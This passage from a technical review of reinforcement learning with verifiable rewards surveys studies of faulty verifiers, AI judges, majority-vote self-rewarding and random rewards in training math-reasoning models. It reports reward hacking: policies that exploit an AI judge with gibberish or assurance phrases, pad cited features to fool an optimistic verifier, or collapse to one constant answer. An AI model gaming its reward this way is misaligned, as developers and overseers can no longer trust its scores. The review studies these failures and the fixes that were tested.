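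The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the experimenters planted only one simple fault each time, and a real verifier's faults are likely to be more varied and harder to find.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues saw a policy find such faults by itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a hybrid verifier, in which an AI judge checks only the solutions that the rule checker rejects. The judge can recover correct answers written in unusual formats. On one training set, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

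They then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. On the solutions that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, so it seemed better in every way. These are the results of training with each reward, using the best saved version of each policy:

| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% |
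| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules and original judge | 57.3% |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 55.6% |

At around step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, but GPT-4o's score for the same policy did not. GPT-4o's score later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single bracket or a long run of gibberish. On a second training set, the two scores diverged at about step 400, and the best policy scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone. Gupta and Joshi list further experiments in which AI judges rewarded empty or formulaic outputs.

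To see how common these weaknesses were, Huang and colleagues gave 13 kinds of fake answers to a range of judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of those that opened with a phrase such as an assurance that the answer was correct, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. The original judge also accepted nearly a quarter of the answers consisting only of an empty symbol, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to discover the trick. If so, a stronger policy might find it.

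xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted hardly any of the fakes. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Written reasoning may give a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict, but the training result comes from a single run.

### When the true reward starts to fall

Two studies from late 2026 track both proxy and true reward to find out when they diverge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a verifier that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share p of all solutions, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, the policy's true accuracy is p(1 − q).

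If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 40%, accuracy improves from 42% to 48%. If q rises to 50% instead, accuracy falls to 40% although the reward has gone up by the same amount. In general, accuracy falls when

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on q. The first is the share of accepted solutions that are errors. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to this share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The second is overlap between skills. Learning to favour correct solutions over rejected ones may also make accepted errors more or less likely relative to correct solutions.

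In their simulations, accuracy improved along with the reward when 10% of accepted solutions were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, accuracy improved and then declined, and when 50% were wrong, it declined throughout.

They also prove that, in general, one cannot detect the problem from the training record. The verifier gives an accepted error the same reward as a correct solution, so the record would look the same if every accepted solution were correct. Someone who reads the solutions may still notice that they are nonsense, but only by using knowledge of mathematics that the rewards don't contain.

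In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer can spot a dangerous verifier before training. In their non-mathematical task, a 4-billion-parameter model had to cite the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered in each case.

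One faulty verifier checked only that the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalise citing irrelevant ones as well. The policy learned to cite almost every feature, and within the first third of training this padding distinguished it from policies trained on most of the other rewards. By the end, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

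The test before training uses pairs of prepared explanations whose true scores are known. It measures how often the verifier ranks the worse explanation higher, and whether it tends to score explanations too high or too low. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, at the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored too high did more damage. One AI judge made few ranking errors in this test, and the policy trained against it did as well as those trained on the exact reward.

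Random noise could lower the true score about as much as padding did, although they say that it only dilutes the signal. When the verifier misread each feature with a probability of 15%, the true score ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. With ten features, this noise affects about 80% of explanations. Unlike with padding, the noisy verifier's own score was low too, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

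In ten further runs with other models and software, training with the verifier that allowed padding always gave worse results than training with the exact reward. But the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### Which corrections worked

If errors are random and the developer knows their rates, a formula can remove their average effect. Replace each reward r with

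(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

A correct solution then receives an average reward of 1, and a wrong one 0. With the AI judge's error rates on MATH-500, an accepted solution gets 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. The corrected rewards vary more widely as J shrinks. At J = 0.2, with 40% of rewards flipped, they are 3 and −2. The correction must also come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

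A simpler version needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected solutions to a small AI verifier. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule checker. Zhu and Kang tested the method with wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, and it failed even when they supplied the true error rates. The method assumes that every correct solution is equally likely to be rejected, but a wrong label makes the checker reject every correct solution to that question without affecting other questions. Repairing the labels was the only remedy that worked.

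Hybrid verifiers can recover wrongly rejected solutions. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training with the hybrid verifier that used the original judge gained 2.3 points over training with rules alone, but took 25.7% longer. According to Gupta and Joshi, a similar system, TinyV, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. However, adding a judge risks false positives that the model can exploit, as happened in the run with the fine-tuned judge.

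Adding some true labels worked best against exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier for one training step in ten and the faulty one for the rest. Most runs that had plateaued without the exact verifier were then only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using the exact verifier at every second step. The policy usually kept writing the trigger but also learned to solve the problem. Once the faulty verifier accepted every answer, only the exact verifier's steps still affected the policy.

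Moya and colleagues used true labels to correct the updates themselves. Their method checks some accepted solutions and lowers the probability of the errors it finds. It leaves out any part of the adjustment that would change how often the verifier accepts solutions, so that the probability removed from accepted errors goes to correct solutions.

They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. Before reinforcement learning, they had also fine-tuned the model on examples that included wrong answers the verifier accepts, so the experiment shows how a known trick spreads but doesn't show how a policy discovers one. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of solutions, but only 2.2% were correct.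 With the correction, accuracy was 97.2% when they checked every accepted solution and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

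## The model's own majority vote as the reward (2025–2026)

Answer keys and trusted judges require money or human effort, and may not exist for new problems. Since 2025, several groups have therefore trained models on pseudo-labels, treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. This often works because correct attempts agree, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. But the policy is now its own verifier, so every update changes both.

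### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues call their version Self-Rewarded Training. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw 16 problems and have the model write 32 solutions to each.
2. Take the most common final answer to each problem as its label. Solutions without a readable answer don't vote.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Make one reinforcement-learning update, then repeat with the updated model.

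Using the model's majority vote as the reward takes no more compute than training with an answer key, because reinforcement learning already needs a group of solutions to each problem. Earlier methods fine-tuned on majority answers for one or a few rounds, whereas this one recomputes the labels at every step.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 old AIME problems, and DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 competition problems. They tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on AMC, an easier contest. Peak accuracy was about double the base model's for all three training sets. For the MATH and old AIME training sets, it matched the peak from training on true answers.

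On DAPO, Self-Rewarded Training at first improved at the same rate as training on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

The reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped just as accuracy collapsed. By then, the model was responding to every problem with a string of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer.

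### Why a constant answer earns the full reward

With many attempts, the average reward on a problem is roughly the share of attempts that give the most common answer. Writing p(a | x) for the probability that the policy answers problem x with a, training maximises

the average over problems of max_a p(a | x).

This expression doesn't include the correct answer. A model that answers each problem correctly 60% of the time earns a reward of 0.6, while a model that answers 6 to every problem earns 1.

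Always giving the same answer earns the maximum reward of 1, as would solving every problem on every attempt, but it is much easier to learn. The KL penalty does little to prevent this at the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, because a rise in reward from 0.6 to 1 outweighs the penalty for any divergence below 400. Once every attempt agrees, all the advantages are zero, so further training can't undo the collapse.

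### How wrong labels can give right rewards

In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues applied the same reward to the test problems, without their answers. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500.

At the start of training on the AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at Beth's cookie problem:

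| Answer | Attempts | Reward from the true answer | Reward from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (most common) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seven other answers, once each | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, and its most common answer, which is used as the label, is wrong. Seven of the ten rewards can still be right, because most of the wrong answers don't match the label either and so correctly get no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happens most when a model's mistakes are scattered, as on the AIME, where the base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

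The two percentages are consistent. Every reward is right on the 37% of problems where the label is right, so reaching 92% overall requires about 87% of the rewards to be right on the other 63% of problems (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 ≈ 0.92).

However, a reward accuracy of 92% is not much higher than the 87% a verifier would achieve by rejecting every attempt from a model that solves 12.9% of the problems. The model would learn nothing from that verifier. In the cookie example, GRPO gives an advantage of +2 to each solution that answers 3 and −0.5 to every other solution, including the correct one. Training on that problem therefore reinforces a mistake, even though 70% of the rewards are right. The useful information about answers must come mainly from the problems where the vote is correct.

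Accuracy on the AIME reached 40.2% after training. If training had only taught the model to always give its initial majority answer to each problem, accuracy would have been about 37%, or 11 problems of 30, so the actual result is only one problem higher. But on AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute such gains to a feedback loop in which a better model produces better labels, which improve the model further.

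The models may also have learned to finish their answers within the limit of 3,072 tokens. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model started at 25.9% accuracy, lower than on problems two levels harder. Training on these easiest problems raised its accuracy to 71.2% and cut its average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624. A model that writes overlong solutions to easy problems can gain many points by finishing more of them, without learning new mathematics.

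The gains also depended on what the model could already do. The smaller model gained 16.8 points on the hardest level of MATH-500 and 45.4 on the easiest. One Mistral model's AIME accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

### The sharpening theory

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the gains and the collapse to sharpening, in which training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely.

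Suppose the policy gives the majority answer with probability p. With a KL penalty of strength β, measured from the current policy, the best possible update multiplies the probability of every majority solution by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The majority's new share is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Take β = 1, so that the multiplier is e, about 2.718. Suppose that 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one and 25% give various others. After one update, the majority's unscaled share is 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087, and the total is 1.087 + 0.60 = 1.687. Dividing by the total gives the new shares, and repeating the calculation gives the next ones:

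| Answer | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 40.0% | 64.4% | 83.1% |
| Right answer | 35.0% | 20.7% | 9.8% |
| Others | 25.0% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

The reward has doubled while accuracy has fallen by more than two-thirds. If the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the same two updates would have raised accuracy to 83.1%.

He et al. prove that the majority's share approaches 100% geometrically, as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update increases its share. In the limit, the policy writes only solutions that end in the initial majority answer, and these keep their original relative probabilities. Real training takes one small step towards the best update each time, so it moves more slowly than in the table.

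The theorem treats each problem separately, so it explains why the model becomes sure of a wrong answer but not why it gives the same answer to every problem. Giving the same answer to every problem requires a tendency learned on some problems to carry over to others.

The assumption of a stable majority is also weakest when two answers are close. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or the sample happens to favour a different answer. Taking more votes removes only the second cause. When the most probable answer is wrong, sampling luck can still produce a correct vote. If the wrong answer starts with a 40% share and the right one with 35%, a vote of 32 attempts picks the right answer about 37% of the time (splitting ties evenly). After one full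 update towards the wrong answer, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using the model's own confidence as the reward. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 cases. In the rest, it strengthened the model's existing preference, whether right or wrong.

### Confidence as the reward

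Voting needs answers that a program can compare. Other methods reward the model's confidence in its own text, which is available for any kind of answer. He and colleagues compared voting with four confidence rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO:

| Reward | What earns more | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with other attempts | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
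| Probability of the whole solution | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Probable tokens on average | Repetition |
| Low token entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three failures. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution has a probability of 35% and a 100-token solution about 0.003%, so multiplying the probabilities favours short solutions. Averaging them removes the penalty on length but rewards the model for adding text it can easily predict, such as a repeated phrase.

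All five rewards initially improved accuracy. He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, but accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting. Training with the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over DAPO. Gupta and Joshi cite one majority-vote run from the study in which accuracy fell from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 over some 260 steps, even though the reward rose throughout.

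*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained models with self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution. Either a frozen copy of the starting model or the current policy can compute it. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy began to exploit the frozen scorer near step 100 but did not exploit the continually updated one during the full 150 steps. Self-certainty collapsed in longer runs by other groups, so updating the scorer may only have delayed the problem.

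Freezing had the opposite effect on majority votes. When Shafayat and colleagues computed all the labels once, using the base model, training became more stable and accuracy was about as good as with updated labels. A frozen confidence model still scores each new text the policy writes, so the policy can learn to write text that the confidence model overrates. Frozen votes give each problem a fixed label that the policy can't influence. Because these labels differ between problems, the policy also can't earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. However, wrong labels are never corrected, even if the model improves.

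### Small training sets

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer. The reward levelled off and accuracy stayed high, but the gain over the base model's own majority vote was limited.

To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO with 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Repeating the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using different random seeds gave the same results.

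One explanation is that the model's attempts soon agree on every problem in a small set, after which the advantages are zero and training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree, so the model can always gain reward by becoming generally more likely to repeat the same answer. He and colleagues also suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. The KL divergence was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that with 512, a difference too small to explain much by itself.

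They also trained on 32 problems for which the base model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were correct, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME and AMC still rose. The model can't have learned correct answers from these labels, so some of the gain from small-set training must have another source.

Training on a small test set is therefore fairly safe, but it has limited use for building a better general model. A fair comparison would give other models the same training.

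### Collapse as a forecast

He and colleagues propose choosing a base model by how long it takes to collapse, which varies between models. They train each candidate with majority voting and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy can fall that far because a fully collapsed model gives the same wrong answer on almost every attempt and gets a reward of 1 for it.

They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that trained for longer before collapsing gained more from later training on true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted those gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, and finding it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs.

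Only seven models were tested. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between these two groups. He and colleagues also say that the method needs no answer key, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the vote's rewards with the true ones, which requires an answer key.

### Problems lost behind a steady average

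Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through TTRL training with three models. Across the three models combined, they classed 44.5% of problems as reliably solved throughout, 21.6% as degraded and 0.7% as learned, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

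The comparison between 21.6% and 0.7% exaggerates the imbalance, because the two categories have different thresholds. A problem counts as degraded if the model solved it in at least half of its early attempts and its success rate later fell by more than 20 percentage points. A problem counts as learned only if its success rate rose from below 15% to at least 50%. A problem that improved from 40% to 95% would count as "marginal stable".

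The damage varied greatly between models. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-7B on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. Qwen3-4B already solved most of the problems reliably, so its majority votes were usually right.

The Llama result also casts doubt on the claim that average accuracy concealed the damage. Llama's success rates on its degraded problems fell by 63 points on average. Given the sizes of the other categories, its overall accuracy at the end of training could have been at most about 45%, but Lin and colleagues report 52.1%. That figure may come from an earlier saved version of the model, in which case testing the final version would have revealed the decline.

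Lin and colleagues' account of how training makes a model worse at some problems is more convincing, and it matches the sharpening theory. Early in training, the majority switches from step to step between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or solving less often, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the period when the right answer can still win.

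They measure the flip rate, which is how often a problem's majority answer changes between steps. It falls as the model settles on an answer, before accuracy visibly drops, and a developer can calculate it without an answer key. Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses it in three ways:

- It reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer is unstable.
- It gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes.
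- It skips most updates on a problem once a contested vote has settled.

For Llama on MATH-500, the share of problems with a notable decline fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method can't distinguish a right minority answer from a wrong one, so it mainly prolongs the competition between answers. Lin and colleagues found it most useful when the model's initial accuracy was 30% to 70%, and its settings may need adjusting for each dataset.

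### When the model also writes the problems

R-Zero (2025) also removes the fixed set of problems. One model writes problems and another solves them, and a majority vote provides the labels. The problem writer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident, and a penalty discourages repeated problems.

Such problems suit the solver's training because the rewards vary most when half of the attempts match the label. If a share p of attempts match, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. But the same rule selects problems for which the label is uncertain. If the solver becomes confident about the current problems, the writer must find harder ones to bring agreement back to 50%, and on harder problems the most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

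This design should therefore make the pseudo-labels less accurate each round, even if the solver is improving. Agreement would stay near one half, so the developer could not detect the decline from it and would need to check a sample of each round's labels against a trusted source.

Pseudo-labels can deteriorate even when the problems stay the same. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *When Self-Belief Misleads*) trained three Qwen3 models with each model's own majority vote as the reward and found that label accuracy fell continually before performance dropped sharply. When they excluded problems with wrong labels, training remained stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse, although identifying those problems requires an answer key.

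### Stopping early and choosing easier problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse, which preserves the gains so far but can't extend them. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to decide when to stop.

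They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, where the votes are more reliable. They chose these problems either by the base model's true success rate or by how often its attempts agreed, which can be measured without answers. Both versions avoided reward hacking for three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training with true answers on the whole collection. However, agreement is a poor guide to difficulty when a model repeats the same mistake, and the model may learn less from easy problems. Reward hacking could also still appear with longer training.

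### Labels for a fifth of the problems

Another option is to provide true answers for some of the problems. Wang and colleagues found that labelling 20% of them prevented collapse when those problems were chosen well, but not when they were chosen at random.

They choose problems by how much a true label would change the update. For each problem, they list the GRPO advantages of all G attempts twice, once using the true answer (A_i) and once using the majority answer (Ã_i), and calculate the distance between the lists:

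gap = √( Σ (A_i − Ã_i)² ).

If 8 of 20 attempts give the same wrong answer, 7 give the right one and 5 give a mixture of others, the gap between the advantages computed from the majority vote and those computed from the true label is about 8.0. If none of the 20 attempts is right, the true label gives every attempt the same reward, so all the true advantages are zero and the gap is only about 4.5. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and the true label adds nothing. The most valuable labels are therefore for problems that the model often solves but where a wrong answer wins the vote.

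Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so this version only shows what an ideal choice could achieve. The practical version, called CARE, uses two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the second predicts the size of the gap. Their inputs include the distribution of answers, the lengths of the solutions and the model's internal activations. CARE trains on the majority answers that the first classifier rates as likely to be right. Among the other problems, it requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest.

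With a 20% labelling budget, CARE outperformed TTRL across several model families and sizes, and came much closer to the results of training with every true answer. The improvement comes partly from the requested labels and partly from dropping unreliable votes. The method assumes that someone can supply a correct answer on request, which is hardest for problems beyond human experts.

### A formal proof as a check on the vote

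A proof checker can replace the labeller for problems that translate into formal language. In *JURY-RL* (2026), Chen, Fu and colleagues use the vote only to propose an answer. An automated system translates the problem and proposed answer into Lean and tries to prove the result. If it succeeds, solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The system checks only the most common answer, so each problem needs just one verification.

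When a check fails, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate or prove it. The majority answer then gets a slight penalty, and the other answers get a larger reward the more often they appear among the remaining attempts. Suppose the correct answer is 6, eight attempts give 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 8 and 12, and the system can't prove 3. After GRPO's normalisation, only the 6s are encouraged, with an advantage of about +1.46 each. The 8 and the 12 each have −1.37, and each 3 has −0.04.

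This fallback does harm when the majority was right but the proof attempt failed, because the runner-up is then wrong. The system accepted only 88.0% of correct answers, so this can happen. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong. Lean checks the proof reliably, but the translation can misstate the problem.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. These are the averages over nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics:

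| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Vote with proof check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The proof check nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-1.7B and closed it for the other two models. The tie for Qwen2.5-7B depends on general-knowledge questions, where the proof-checked model scored 4.9 points higher. On the five mathematics benchmarks alone, the model trained on true answers scored 48.4 and the proof-checked model scored 46.9. For the two smaller models, the proof-checked versions scored slightly higher in mathematics.

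One variant kept rewarding the majority answer even when the proof attempt failed. By the published formula, this is the same as plain majority voting, because the majority answer earns a reward of 1 either way. But the variant averaged 28.26 for Qwen3-1.7B and 34.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is 4 to 7 points below majority voting. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that rewarding unverified answers speeds up collapse. Since both methods have the same reward under the formula, a better explanation is variation between runs, perhaps in when each one collapsed. Gaps of 2 or 3 points between the other methods are therefore uncertain too.

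A less reliable check may still help if it only adjusts the votes. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 25% to 39% of the answers a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving the accepted answers extra weight improved on plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding all rejected answers made results worse.

He and colleagues also had Qwen3-1.7B-Base judge its own answers to puzzles where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Reward accuracy dipped at around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting its own judgements, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. The base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both. Many mathematics problems are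 harder to check, since confirming a final answer can take as much work as solving the problem.

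## Score gains from random and wrong rewards (2025–2026)

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin flips, which carry no information about correctness. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for training on true answers. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that any other reward worked.

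### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 solutions per problem and no KL penalty. They changed only the reward:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Matching the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers by the untrained model | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect labels | Matching that most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 points |
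| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Format | Putting any final answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Zhu and Kang found that some of the labels treated as incorrect were actually correct, which makes the score gains from incorrect labels less surprising. The gains from random rewards are harder to explain, because those rewards use no labels.

Rewarding solutions at random with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, instead of 50%, eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 solutions contains any reward, and the other groups have advantages of zero. With 64 problems per step, roughly one problem contributed to each update.

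The gains were mostly limited to Qwen models. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and the Llama models usually gained little or got worse under the spurious rewards.

The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, and rewards based on true answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than all the models, the four substitute rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on true answers did clearly better.

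### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO strengthens whatever a model already does often, and that Qwen2.5-Math often does something useful.

GRPO makes several updates from each batch of solutions, eight in these experiments. After the first update, the policy already differs from the one that wrote the solutions. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. To stop one batch from moving the policy too far, GRPO limits each token's contribution to

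min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where A is the solution's advantage and ε is 0.2, so that "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a rewarded solution gets no further push upwards once ρ passes 1.2. A token in an unrewarded solution gets no further push downwards once ρ drops below 0.8.

When rewards are coin flips, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8. It therefore moves a token's probability back toward its earlier value when that probability has changed a lot.

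This pull affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 never meets the downward pull, because its probability would have to reach 1.02, but it meets an upward pull if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 meets the downward pull at 0.024. Over many batches, random drift could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues found that the average token probability rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly level without it.

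The useful habit in their account is writing code. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 solutions contained Python, although the model could not run the code and had to predict its output. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%.

There is good evidence that using Python itself helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Shao and colleagues made every solution open with a sentence saying it would use Python, the model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training with a reward only for the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unlike the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic, because its solutions with code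 were better than its average.

However, the increased use of code cannot explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of solutions that used code from 65% to 95.6% would have added only about 10 points. Other habits probably contributed. Qwen2.5-Math tends to repeat itself, and rewarding it for avoiding repetition also raised its score. When rewards were based on the true answers, the share of solutions with code rose, then fell as the model's solutions in ordinary language became more accurate. This suggests that the model also learned something beyond using code more often.

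The evidence that clipping explains the gains is weaker than the evidence for code. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the average gain disappeared, but individual runs varied widely and some did well. When they instead avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, accuracy stayed steady, but these runs made an eighth as many updates and so had less opportunity to change.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO and similar methods with two algorithms that follow an unbiased estimate of the reward's gradient. With these two algorithms, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance changed under true rewards but stayed steady under random ones. This is evidence that the update rule causes the score changes seen under random rewards, though GRPO's reward normalisation could be responsible as well as its clipping.

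### Problems the model had already memorised

Another explanation is contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0% |
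| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The missing text often contains information needed to solve the problem, so neither chance nor mathematical skill can explain this result. The model's training data must have included many of these problems, probably with solutions.

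To test whether random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. Each problem combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, in a separate run, on 700 ten-step problems. They kept 300 problems of each length for validation.

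The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never earn a reward. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was instead

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct value is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns 0.75, and one that is off by 100 earns 0.49.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable, and the slight improvement on five-step problems mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

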